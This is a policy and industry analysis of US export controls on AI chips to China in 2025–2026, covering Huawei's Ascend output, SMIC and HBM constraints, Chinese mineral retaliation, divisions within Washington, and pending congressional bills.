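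The table shows AI chip shipments in China as counted by the research company IDC. The 2025 figures come from Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of of local market*, and the early 2026 figures come from Báo Mới's *Huawei thu hẹp khoảng cách với Nvidia ngay tại Trung Quốc*. The 2026 unit counts for the smaller companies are calculated from their rounded market shares.

| Supplier | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
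|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2.2 million (55%) | 678,000 (34%) |
| Huawei | 812,000 (20%) | 572,000 (28%) |
| T-Head, owned by Alibaba | 265,000 (7%) | about 140,000 (7%) |
| Cambricon | not given here | about 100,000 (5%) |
| Kunlunxin, owned by Baidu | not given here | about 80,000 (4%) |
| Hygon | not given here | about 60,000 (3%) |
| Whole market | about 4 million | 2 million |

Nvidia shipped 44% fewer chips than in the first half of 2025, but the whole market grew by about 5% because other suppliers, most of them Chinese, more than made up for the decline. Nvidia had claimed 95% of the market before the sanctions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent*. Some analysts expect Chinese chips to reach 90% of the market.

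Unit counts are a poor measure of computing power, however, and IDC did not specify whether its Nvidia figure includes smuggled Blackwells. Jensen Huang has put Nvidia's share at zero, which can't be true if it covers all the chips IDC counted. If all 678,000 Nvidia chips were H20s, they had the arithmetic power of about 100,000 H100s, while Huawei's chips had the power of more than 300,000. If a quarter were smuggled Blackwells, Nvidia's chips had the power of about 500,000 H100s, still well ahead of Huawei's.

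The smaller Chinese suppliers are growing less evenly than their plans suggest. Cambricon wanted to make 500,000 chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*, but shipped only a fifth of that in the first half of the year. Global Times' *China's 'Nvidia alternative' Moore Threads posts 147.42% growth in H1 revenue* (2026) reports that Moore Threads, another designer, more than doubled its revenue over the same period, but only to $257 million. The company still made a small loss.

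### Huawei's designs

Huawei's main AI chip in 2026 is the Ascend 950. It performs about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, half as many as an H100, which gives it a TPP of about 8,000. That is more than three times the H20's TPP and well above the threshold at which American chips need a licence. Beijing therefore loses little arithmetic power by refusing the H20, although an H200 performs twice as many operations per second as an Ascend 950.

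The gap is much larger against Nvidia's current chips. Epoch AI calculates that a B300, a Blackwell chip, does nearly seven times as many 4-bit operations as an Ascend 950, and expects the gap to reach about 17.5 times in 2027 as Nvidia moves to its Rubin generation. If the better version of the Ascend 950 costs $20,000 and a B300 costs $40,000, the B300 does only about 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar, and both deliver the same memory bandwidth per dollar. The Ascend may therefore be competitive for a buyer who mostly runs models and whose chips are often limited by memory bandwidth.

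Huawei plans to double the performance of its Ascend chips with each generation. According to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up*, Huawei has moved the Ascend 960 up to the first quarter of 2027, which it says is three quarters ahead of schedule. The Ascend 970 is due in 2028. Epoch AI expects it to be the first Ascend chip to come close to Nvidia's B200, which came out in late 2024, so Huawei would still be about four years behind.

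Huawei partly compensates for its weaker chips by connecting more of them. Nvidia links 72 Blackwell chips in a rack so that any chip can exchange data with any other at full speed. Huawei's CloudMatrix system links 384 Ascend chips, and its new SuperPoD links up to 8,192. In the SuperPoD, data between distant chips has to pass through shared connections that may be congested, so programmers need to keep the heaviest traffic between neighbouring chips. Huawei hasn't published the measurements that would show how well this works.

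### Making the chips at SMIC

SMIC can't buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, so it prints the finest patterns with older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. These can't draw such fine lines in one pass, so SMIC exposes the same layer several times. Each extra pass takes time and adds a chance of error. SMIC's best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process behind Nvidia's Rubin.

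With this method, the yield (the share of chips on a silicon wafer that work) is about 40%, compared with the usual 80%, according to industry insiders cited in Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. A larger die (a single piece of silicon in a chip package) is more likely to contain a defect, which probably explains why Huawei built the Ascend 950 from two dies of about 400 square millimetres each. The dies in the previous model, the 910C, were about 665 square millimetres each.

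A standard 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 140 of the smaller dies. If 40% work, and 80% of the packages assembled from them are good, then

140 × 0.4 ÷ 2 × 0.8 ≈ 22 chips

Each chip has half the power of an H100, so one wafer yields about 11 H100-equivalents. For comparison, a TSMC wafer has room for about 65 dies of the size Blackwell uses. At an 80% yield and with the same packaging losses, it makes about 21 Blackwells, or 52 H100-equivalents. SMIC would need almost five wafers to match it. (This is a little unfair to SMIC, because dies as large as Blackwell's probably yield less than 80%.)

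Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.07 million Ascend 950s in 2026, which would take around 4,000 wafers a month. That would be 7% or 20% of SMIC's capacity for advanced chips, depending on which estimate is right. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a 2025 forecast, put that capacity at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026. Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC aims to increase it fivefold to 100,000 over two years, which implies a starting point of only about 20,000.

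The smaller figure fits better with complaints about a wafer shortage. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, identify SMIC's capacity as a more immediate constraint than chip design. The same factories also make Huawei's phone processors. Huawei could probably still get enough wafers for several times as many AI chips if Beijing gave those chips priority, but it would have much more trouble getting enough memory for them.

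### High-bandwidth memory

SMIC's wafers account for only part of Huawei's 2026 output, because Huawei is also using up components it obtained abroad. Epoch AI divides the year's production by where its memory comes from. The H100-equivalents in the table are based on 8-bit speed, except for the 910C, which Epoch rates on 16-bit speed. The totals are rounded.

| Chip | Memory | Units | H100-equivalents |
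|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Chinese, slower than ordinary HBM | 750,000 | 375,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 | 345,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

Epoch expects Nvidia to ship 23 million H100-equivalents, and even at the high end of its range, Huawei's output is only 6% of Nvidia's. Huawei's total equals about 350,000 GB300s, not much more than Qatar's allowance through 2028. IDC's market shares imply total Chinese output of around 1.5 million H100-equivalents a year, on the generous assumption that other Chinese chips are as powerful as Huawei's.

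About 44% of Huawei's computing power in 2026 depends on foreign memory that American controls were meant to keep out. Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in the months before the December 2024 ban, and Epoch expects that supply to run out in 2026. Many of the main dies in the 910C are foreign too. Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC despite the controls, according to SemiAnalysis figures in The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*. The rise in Huawei's market share therefore overstates how far Chinese factories have replaced foreign ones.

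This stockpile also helps explain why Huawei made far more AI chips in 2025 than the maximum of 200,000 that Jeffrey Kessler had given Congress. Epoch, IDC and SemiAnalysis all estimate that it made about 800,000. Estimates for 2026 vary more. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* summarises an earlier Bloomberg report, which gave a target of 600,000 910Cs and up to 1.6 million dies across the Ascend line, enough for about 800,000 two-die chips. Huawei's shipments of 572,000 in the first half suggest a total closer to Epoch's estimate of 1.5 million.

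CXMT, China's largest maker of ordinary computer memory (DRAM), now has to supply most of the memory that used to come from the stockpile. It plans limited production of HBM3E, the type of high-bandwidth memory used in Nvidia's H200 and Blackwell chips, but only 20% to 30% of what it makes is usable, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, the Korean market leader. At SK Hynix's yield, CXMT's production lines would supply almost three times as much. In tests, CXMT's chips also performed more like the previous generation.

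It is uncertain what type of memory the 950PR uses, and the chip makes up half of Huawei's units. Huawei says the chip has HBM of its own design, but Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* notes that the company has not named the manufacturer. Epoch AI infers from a photograph that the memory is closer to the low-power kind used in phones. The chip's bandwidth is less than half that of the 950DT, which supports Epoch's view. If Huawei has a large secret source of true HBM, its prospects are considerably better than Epoch thinks.

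CXMT has plenty of money for the work. It earned a net profit of $8.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about thirty times what SMIC spent on research in the same period. Almost all of the profit came from ordinary DRAM, which the AI boom has made scarce and expensive worldwide. American companies can still sell ordinary DRAM in China, so little of this profit is due to a protected market.

More factories will take time to close the gap. Epoch AI uses forecasts in which CXMT's HBM production grows from 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 at the end of 2028. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei would make about a million H100-equivalents in 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output that year. In a very optimistic case, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million in 2030, well below Nvidia's output but several times the 2.8 million that ChinaTalk counted in use by Chinese companies in the spring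 of 2026. For a government that worries about what China can do with its chips, the increase over what Chinese companies had in 2026 matters more than Nvidia's lead in sales.

### Packaging and software

China is stronger in packaging, because foreign companies have sent much of this work there for decades. Huawei hopes to use that experience to get around SMIC's limits. Its LogicFolding technique stacks one layer of processor circuits on another, so more transistors fit into the same area. Huawei reports that the technique raised transistor density in a 2026 phone chip by 54%.

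An AI chip is much harder to stack than a phone chip because its dies are larger. Suppose 70% of 137-square-millimetre phone dies have no defects. At the same defect rate per unit area, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would be good. A stack needs two good dies, so about half of the phone stacks would work but only about 1% of the large ones. Huawei can test dies before joining them, or use smaller ones, but either adds cost or complexity. The company doesn't plan to use LogicFolding in an Ascend chip until 2030.

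Software has held Huawei back more visibly. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but couldn't complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia chips. Epoch AI judges that Huawei's programming system, CANN, is still years behind Nvidia's CUDA, and that Ascend chips therefore deliver less of their rated speed.

The argument that export controls are self-defeating is strongest here, because no control can take away the improvements Chinese developers make when they have to use Ascend chips. Huawei has also published much of CANN's code and redesigned the Ascend 950 to run programs more like Nvidia's chips do.

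### Models trained on Chinese chips

Chinese companies have trained large models on Ascend chips, but few of their leading ones. Huawei reported in May 2025 that it had trained Pangu Ultra MoE, a model with 718 billion parameters, on 6,000 of its own chips. Zhipu, a Beijing developer, said in January 2026 that it had trained its image generator GLM-Image entirely on Huawei hardware. iFlytek makes a similar claim for its Spark models. Each company benefits from the publicity, and Huawei's engineers know the chips better than any customer does. Still, these cases show that the R2 failure came from immature tools, not a basic limit of the hardware.

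DeepSeek's V4, released in April 2026, is the most important model closely tied to Chinese chips. DeepSeek optimised it for Ascend, gave Huawei but not Nvidia early access, and serves the model to users on Ascend hardware. None of this shows which chips trained V4. The Blackwell traces described earlier, which include at least one DeepSeek model released since April, suggest that DeepSeek still relies on Nvidia for training.

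DeepSeek also plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia to run its models, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. These chips would have the computing power of about 80,000 H100s and make up half the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Running models on Chinese chips frees more of China's scarce Nvidia chips to train the next model.

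### Controls on chipmaking tools

The Dutch government has barred ASML from selling extreme ultraviolet machines to China since 2019 and the best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines since 2023. Chinese companies responded by buying large numbers of the DUV machines they could still get. China's share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15% in 2022 to 40% in 2024. By one estimate, Chinese factories now have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023.

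The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would cover most of the remaining DUV machines. As introduced in April 2026, it would give Washington 150 days, with a possible 90-day extension, to persuade allied governments to adopt matching restrictions. If they refused, the Commerce Department would have to impose its own limits on foreign manufacturers (Zhang, 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*). The Dutch foreign minister said in November that his government wanted to stop the bill.

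Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed by early December to attach the measure to the annual defence bill, but Congress had not yet passed it. The leaders also softened a provision that would have stopped ASML from repairing and updating restricted machines in designated Chinese factories. The revised version lets companies do this work with American permission. Because chipmaking machines need constant maintenance, requiring a licence for servicing gives Washington some influence over machines already in China.

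The bill would affect memory as well as processors. CXMT also uses DUV machines and needs more of them to expand its HBM production. But it is already fitting out a large factory in Shanghai and expects volume production there in 2027. If the bill became law at the end of December 2026, American limits might not apply until late August 2027. That would give Chinese companies eight months to buy equipment, and their purchases of HBM before the 2024 ban suggest that they would stock up.

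The main objection to the bill is that it would harm other industries. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, an older type used in cars and household electronics, and it couldn't expand this production without new DUV machines. Toolmakers would also lose sales that help pay for research. ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its sales in 2026, and Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron depend on China more heavily. Stopping ASML's servicing could also help a Chinese rival, which might hire ASML's local staff and take the machines apart. The softened version of the bill would reduce that last risk by allowing routine repairs, so it may be better policy as well as easier for allies to accept.

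### What statistical studies have found

Economists have studied older American restrictions on Chinese companies in more detail than the AI chip rules. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2024) compared American suppliers whose Chinese customers came under export controls with unaffected suppliers. The affected suppliers became more likely to drop Chinese customers, including ones that the controls did not target. The study found no sign that they replaced them with new partners in the United States or friendly countries. The affected suppliers' profitability, employment and bank borrowing fell, and their combined market value fell by about $130 billion.

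These losses are hard to reconcile with the CSIS study mentioned earlier, which found no harm to innovation at thirty firms, unless a company can lose sales without cutting research. Nvidia, an extreme example, increased its research spending from $7.3 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2023 to $12.9 billion in the year that ended in January 2025, because demand for AI chips outside China grew much faster than its Chinese business shrank. A toolmaker without such growth in demand would be less able to absorb the loss.

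*Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling* (Han, Jiang and Mei, 2024) uses patents to measure how closely inventors in the two countries build on each other's work. In fields where they came to do so less, Chinese firms produced more patents but became less productive and less valuable. This is consistent with companies working hard to reinvent things they used to buy. But the result is a correlation, and Chinese subsidies could have caused both the increase in patents and the decoupling.

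China's own export controls provide better evidence of cause and effect. Alfaro, Fadinger, Schymik and Virananda (2025) studied its restrictions on exports of rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics. Industries outside China that relied heavily on these metals then innovated more and increased their exports. Export controls can clearly provoke the kind of response that Huawei's supporters describe. But a company trying to use less of a metal can redesign its products in many ways, while SMIC has found no good replacement for an extreme ultraviolet machine.

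### Chinese chips abroad

Chinese companies have offered AI chips to foreign buyers, but outsiders can confirm few deliveries. Bloomberg reported in July 2025 that Huawei had offered customers in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Thailand a few thousand older Ascend 910B chips, and that none had signed. In May 2025, a Malaysian deputy minister announced a project with 3,000 Ascend chips, but her office withdrew the statement within a day and Huawei said it had sold none in the country. The same month, BIS warned that using Ascend chips could break American export rules because Huawei had probably violated those rules to obtain them. Gulf companies that hope to buy Nvidia chips have good reason to take that warning seriously.

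Huawei has since become more ambitious. Wang Tao, its rotating chairman, said in September 2026 that the company would "offer the world a new option", and Bloomberg has reported that it is exploring Malaysia and Egypt. The American rule of November 2026, which requires licences for advanced chips sent to Malaysia, may improve Huawei's chances there.

Supply will limit what Huawei can offer. To match the 35,000 GB300s that Washington approved for Humain in 2025, Huawei would have to send Saudi Arabia about 175,000 Ascend 950s, a tenth of its computing output for 2026. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent have already ordered chips that Huawei is struggling to make. SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, says the industry expects a severe shortage of manufacturing capacity from 2027 until at least the middle of 2028. Until then, Beijing could subsidise a few prominent foreign projects but couldn't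 equip a Gulf state's main data centres without depriving Chinese developers of chips.

### Separating the effect of the controls from Chinese policy

Some Chinese substitution would have happened without the controls. CXMT reached about 10% of the world's DRAM revenue even though Chinese buyers could import DRAM freely and American limits on its chipmaking tools made growth harder. The best test of whether controls cause substitution would be whether Chinese suppliers gain share faster in restricted products than in otherwise similar unrestricted ones.

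Local companies' share of chipmaking-tool sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026. Export controls tightened during those years, but subsidies were also heavy, and figures for each type of tool would help separate the two effects. Machines that bond one die to another, for example, are mostly free of controls. China's share of sales at Besi, a Dutch company that makes them, rose from about 27% in early 2025 to 45% by the end of the year. Chinese buyers evidently still choose foreign machines when they can get good ones. Yet the Chinese toolmaker Naura introduced a rival bonding machine in March 2026, even though no ban protected it from foreign competition.

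When Washington allowed Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200, Beijing prevented a large shift back to Nvidia, so Chinese policy rather than American controls now sustains much of the demand for Chinese chips. That policy might still have been less strict without the 2022 controls. Chinese officials may have needed them to persuade companies to accept worse chips, and may now keep the policy because Huawei's customers have already done much of the work of switching.

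Huawei's 2026 output of Ascend chips, 880,000 H100-equivalents, is a rough upper limit on how far the controls have backfired so far, since at most they caused all of it. BIS has approved about the same number of AI chips for China, and if these were all H200s, Beijing could have matched Huawei's output by letting them in. The controls could still backfire in the 2030s if Chinese factories catch up, and the MATCH Act may provide an early sign. If the act passes and bonding machines stay unrestricted, a faster rise in Chinese toolmakers' share of DUV machines than of bonding machines would suggest that controls drive substitution, while a similar rise in both would suggest that Chinese policy does.

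## Retaliation, company lobbying and Congress

Between April 2025 and November 2026, the Trump administration banned the H20, allowed it again, opened the way for the much stronger H200 and then restricted the rental of American chips abroad. The strategic arguments changed far less during this period than what China could do to American manufacturers and who had influence in Washington. Huawei never had enough good chips for Chinese developers, and American officials kept giving the same warnings about military use.

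### What Chinese minerals add to the cost of refusing

China can answer chip controls by withholding materials that American factories need. Retaliation adds a term to the earlier inequality, so selling makes sense if

R + A + D + (p × M) > (L × H) + F

where M is the harm from losing Chinese minerals and p is how much a refusal raises the chance of that loss. In the earlier example of a direct sale to China, selling was worthwhile only if the harm from the chips was below $5 billion. Suppose a refusal adds a 20% chance of a cut-off that would cost $50 billion. The limit rises to $15 billion, although the chips are no less dangerous than before.

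The size of M depends on the mineral. China produced 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, about 80% of the natural graphite and 36% of the mined antimony in 2025, according to US Geological Survey estimates cited in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). With σ at 2, the earlier formula for a hegemon's power implies that withholding these supplies would raise the price of gallium a hundredfold, of graphite fivefold and of antimony by about half.

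Buyers can reduce the harm from mineral export bans with stockpiles, recycling and smuggling. Reuters found in July 2025 that antimony was reaching the United States through Thailand and Mexico despite a Chinese ban, much as American chips were reaching China through Malaysia. The U.S. Geological Survey estimated in 2024 that losing all Chinese gallium and germanium would cost the American economy about $3.4 billion, a modest amount for a country of that size. Rare earths gave Beijing more leverage because carmakers and arms manufacturers can't quickly replace the magnets made from them. Ford closed a Chicago factory for a week in May 2025 because it lacked magnets.

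### From the minerals ban to the truce

VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) traces the Chinese measures to December 2024, when the Biden administration restricted high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking tools.

| Date | United States | China | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Expands its chip controls | Bans exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States | VOA |
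| April 2025 | Announces worldwide tariffs | Imposes controls on seven rare earths | VOA |
| October 2025 | Agrees a truce at the end of the month | Broadens the rare-earth controls, then agrees the truce | VOA |
| November 2025 | Begins carrying out the truce | Suspends the minerals ban until 27 November 2026 | The Straits Times |
| November 2026 | Restricts remote access to chips | Threatens countermeasures, then extends the suspension to 27 January 2027 | The Straits Times |

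Only some of China's retaliation was about chips. China imposed rare-earth controls in April 2025 in response to Trump's tariffs. Its October controls were more closely linked to an American export control. On 29 September 2025, BIS extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. Ten days later, China announced that it would require licences for some foreign-made products containing small amounts of its rare earths. Like the American foreign direct product rule, this requirement applied worldwide.

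Trump and Xi Jinping, China's president, met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. China agreed to suspend its October controls, and BIS suspended its ownership rule for a year from 10 November. The BIS suspension is the clearest case of retaliation changing an American decision, because the two governments suspended their measures as parts of one bargain, and nothing about Chinese subsidiaries had changed in the six weeks since BIS had thought the rule necessary. A company relying on the suspension after November 2026 would need to check whether BIS renewed it.

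The H20's return in July 2025 is a less certain case. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, told Reuters that month that the chip's return was part of the deal on rare-earth magnets. But Jensen Huang had also been lobbying for the H20, and he might have succeeded without that deal.

### Beijing's threat in November 2026

BIS announced the remote-access rule three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and the rule took effect on the day of the meeting. China's Commerce Ministry said it would take countermeasures if the United States insisted on "going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The ministry had responded less strongly in June, when the US Commerce Department closed other gaps in the chip rules. It only urged Washington to change course, according to Global Times' *China urges US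 to correct erroneous practices* (2026).

Beijing could easily have carried out the threat by letting the suspension of its minerals ban expire on 27 November. Instead, the ministry announced an extension three days before that date. A subsidiary of China Southern Airlines then agreed to buy 50 Boeing jets. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) states that China suspended only one clause of its 2024 notice, and that exports to American military users remain illegal.

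Beijing's restraint has several plausible explanations. Xi faces a party leadership congress in 2027 and wants stable relations with the United States before then, according to *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the Chinese Commerce Ministry, told Bloomberg that Beijing was being patient while the United States decided what it wanted, and that different American agencies had "different practices". If Beijing thinks Trump may yet overrule the departments behind the rule, it has good reason to deal with him first.

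Zhou added that China's response would depend on how much the rule hurt Chinese companies. The rule has already hurt some. Moonshot AI cancelled a $150 million lease of Nvidia B300 chips, and Samsung and TSMC stopped some shipments to Chinese customers while they waited for licences, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*. The Institute for Progress had forecast that chips rented abroad would supply nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027, so strict enforcement would hurt Chinese developers much more.

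The rule went ahead despite the threat, and the truce survived. November 2026 was thus quite different from October 2025, when each side escalated until both backed down. One explanation is that both governments learned from the earlier round how much they could lose. Another is that Beijing is waiting to see how the rule works before it uses its leverage.

### The Shenzhen summit and the dates ahead

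Trump and Xi had already met in Beijing in May 2026 and in Washington in September. According to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), those meetings produced a framework for cutting tariffs on $30 billion of trade and extended the truce to 10 January 2027. The November meeting settled nothing on chips. Another Bloomberg report, carried by NDTV, says Trump seemed keen to distinguish between the most sophisticated chips, which the United States would keep from China, and less advanced ones that American companies could sell. US policy on the H200 rests on the same distinction, so Beijing had reason to think the November rule was not a complete change of course.

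Trump expects Xi to attend the G20 summit of large economies in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). Congress was negotiating its defence bill in early December, before the summit. If the two leaders don't extend the truce there or soon afterwards, China's pause on its additional rare-earth controls ends on 10 January. So do its suspensions of an extra 24% tariff on American goods, port fees and sanctions on American companies, according to *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026), an article on a German investors' website. The minerals ban would return on 27 January.

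Both governments are also preparing for the talks to fail. On 25 November Washington announced plans for a 20% tariff on Chinese goods over excess manufacturing capacity. On 30 November it warned American companies that doing business in China increasingly exposed them to prosecution and the seizure of assets. A former Trump official said the warning was meant to give Washington leverage against China's hold on minerals, according to Mediafax's *Confiscări de active, urmăriri penale și interdicții de călătorie*. The same day, China announced that it would require export licences for certain walking robots and their parts from 29 December. None of these measures concerns AI chips, but any of them could end the truce and so expose American chip policy to the threat of a minerals cut-off.

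### Divided departments

Christopher Padilla, a former senior Commerce Department official, called it unprecedented for BIS to distance itself from the remote-access rule by crediting the Treasury and the National Security Council. He said this might indicate a breakdown in coordination, according to UA.News' *US restricts Chinese companies’ remote access to AI chips*. BIS still issued the text under the name of its head, Jeffrey Kessler.

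The departments had been fighting over Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company under investigation for diverting Nvidia chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 13 November that his department, the State and Defense Departments and the US Trade Representative had wanted for months to put Megaspeed on the Entity List. "Commerce has the pen," he said, according to Boston 25 News' *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chip exports* (2026), an Associated Press report.

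Commerce can slow an Entity List decision even when it lacks the votes to win. A committee of the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy Departments, joined by the Treasury where appropriate, adds companies to the list by majority vote. According to Bessent, three of the five departments were in favour. But Commerce chairs the committee, and BIS drafts and publishes the listing. The delay mattered because Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary reportedly kept receiving Nvidia chips for months after the investigation began.

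Officials have given different reasons for the delay. Trump said Lutnick may have wanted to avoid an escalation with China. If so, fear of retaliation protected a suspected smuggler. But Trump also had an interest in finding a respectable explanation for his Commerce Secretary's conduct. The New York Times reported that Lutnick had resisted tighter limits on Nvidia's sales. A person familiar with the BIS investigation told the Associated Press that Nvidia had not intervened in it.

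The dispute among officials is about more than whether to trade with China. Bessent has led the American side in trade talks with Beijing, and he sat beside Trump opposite Xi in Shenzhen days after his department helped write the rule. He may think that chip controls and a trade truce can coexist, or that new controls give him something to concede in the talks.

### The pressure to approve H200 sales

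The Information reported in the same week that Kessler had rushed H200 approvals, and two of its sources said he had sometimes told staff to approve exports over other departments' objections (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*).

Overriding another department isn't necessarily improper. When departments disagree on a licence, a committee chaired by a Commerce official can decide, and the losing department can appeal to a higher committee and eventually to the president. The allegation is more serious if Kessler ordered approvals before the other departments had a proper chance to object, but it is unclear from the public accounts whether that happened.

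Licensing records show that BIS did not approve everything. It approved every chip that Tencent, Baidu and BYD requested, but only 75,000 (about 8%) of the roughly 950,000 requested by Alibaba, one of the largest applicants, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*. However, the records end in May, and The Information's sources described pressure in "recent months", so the two accounts may concern different licences.

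The records also weaken the criticism that BIS approved sales to companies on the Pentagon's list of alleged military-backed firms. Of the four buyers now on the list, only Tencent was on it when BIS approved the sales. Eastland and Ford report in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* that the Pentagon briefly added the other three in February 2026, withdrew the list, and restored them in June. Tencent alone accounts for 17% of the approved chips, compared with 31% for all four. BIS could still have guessed in March that the Pentagon considered Alibaba military-backed.

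The remote-access rule is the decision that this division most plausibly influenced. BIS credited two other bodies with the rule, and Bessent had publicly complained about Commerce's delays days before. But The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* described Commerce as completing the rule itself on 12 November. Commerce may therefore have done more of the work than it later admitted, and credited the Treasury to deflect anger from Nvidia and Beijing.

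### Nvidia's access and the sale of the H200

Nvidia argues that sales to China serve American interests, and Huang made that case to the president more often than most companies could. He visited the White House on 29 September 2026 to discuss AI safety, and Trump gave him the National Medal of Science in October.

The best evidence that this access changed policy is Trump's decision in December 2025 to allow H200 sales to China. Both The Information and Eastland and Ford report that the decision followed intense lobbying by Huang, who had met Trump in Washington a few days earlier. This doesn't prove that Huang changed Trump's mind. Trump had agreed the truce with Xi only six weeks before and may have wanted to offer Xi something. He also liked the idea of taking a share of the revenue. Huang's influence also had limits, since he never got permission to sell Blackwell chips in China.

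Other American companies wanted tighter rules. Amazon and Microsoft supported a bill in 2025 that would have put American buyers ahead of Chinese ones, according to the Wall Street Journal. Both companies buy large numbers of Nvidia chips and would gain if fewer went abroad. Their position corresponds to the F term in the inequality as directly as Nvidia's corresponds to R.

### The government's own takings

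The Trump administration first asked for money from chip sales in August 2025, when Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay it 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold to China. For the H200, it collects money through the 25% import tariff described earlier. Washington therefore earns money from each licensed chip, but not when a Chinese company rents one in Malaysia. In November 2026, American policy more or less closed the rental market and kept the H200 licences. A government seeking revenue would do the same, but there is no evidence that money was the reason, and the security argument for this combination is strong enough on its own.

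The tariff also raises little money. At the October quarter's level of sales, a year of the tariff would bring in less than 0.05% of federal revenue. If China accepted all 879,000 chips that BIS approved, at no more than $40,000 each, the tariff would raise at most about $9 billion. That might tempt a president who likes to announce deals, but the Treasury seems unlikely to change its view of a security risk for that amount. The White House probably cares more about Nvidia's share price than about the revenue.

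### Huang's resignation and return

Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company, bought about $2 billion worth of Nvidia chips. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that US officials were investigating whether the company had helped Chinese firms evade export controls. Megaspeed said it complied with the law, and Nvidia said it had found no evidence that the chips had been diverted.

Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called the remote-access rule the first policy response to the scandal. Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, also said the controversy had driven the rule, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. The idea can't have come from the scandal, because officials were already drafting the rule in August, as The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI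 Rule to Curb China’s Remote Access* reported at the time. But the scandal very likely decided the date, since nobody would normally choose to announce such a rule three days before a summit with Xi, and it may have stopped Lutnick from delaying any longer.

Nvidia's board at first refused to take Huang back. It reversed itself on 23 November after Trump called for his return and Vice President JD Vance made the case to board members. "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do," Trump said, according to WFTV's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*. CBS News' *Inside Trump's effort to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's CEO* (2026) reports that officials had spent the weekend planning the comeback and gave the company assurances. It also mentions the administration's worries about the economy. Nvidia's shares rose more than 31% on the day of the reversal. With about 24 billion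 shares, that added over $900 billion to the company's value, around a hundred times the most the H200 tariff could raise.

Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, told Bloomberg that the return of Huang, an advocate of chip sales, was "a huge victory" for Beijing because it showed that Trump believed in selling technology to China. But BIS has so far kept the remote-access rule that was introduced in Huang's absence, and Nvidia announced a week after his return that it was applying the rule. Trump also said that Nvidia should continue its internal investigation into whether it had complied with export controls (Orton, 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*). The effect of Huang's return will be easier to judge when BIS revises the rule after the comment period ends in January.

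### Three bills on chip sales and rented computing

Congress has considered several ways to limit the president's freedom to approve chip sales. The table gives the latest confirmed step for three of them, though Congress may have acted since.

| Bill | What it would do | Latest confirmed step |
|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | Make chipmakers offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China and other arms-embargoed countries | The Senate passed it as part of a defence bill in October 2025, but Congress left it out of the final law that December |
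| AI OVERWATCH Act | Give congressional committees 30 days to review and try to block licences for chip sales to China and other rivals | The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in January 2026 |
| Remote Access Security Act | Give BIS explicit power over the use of controlled chips through cloud services | The House passed it in January 2026, but it was not law by 18 November |

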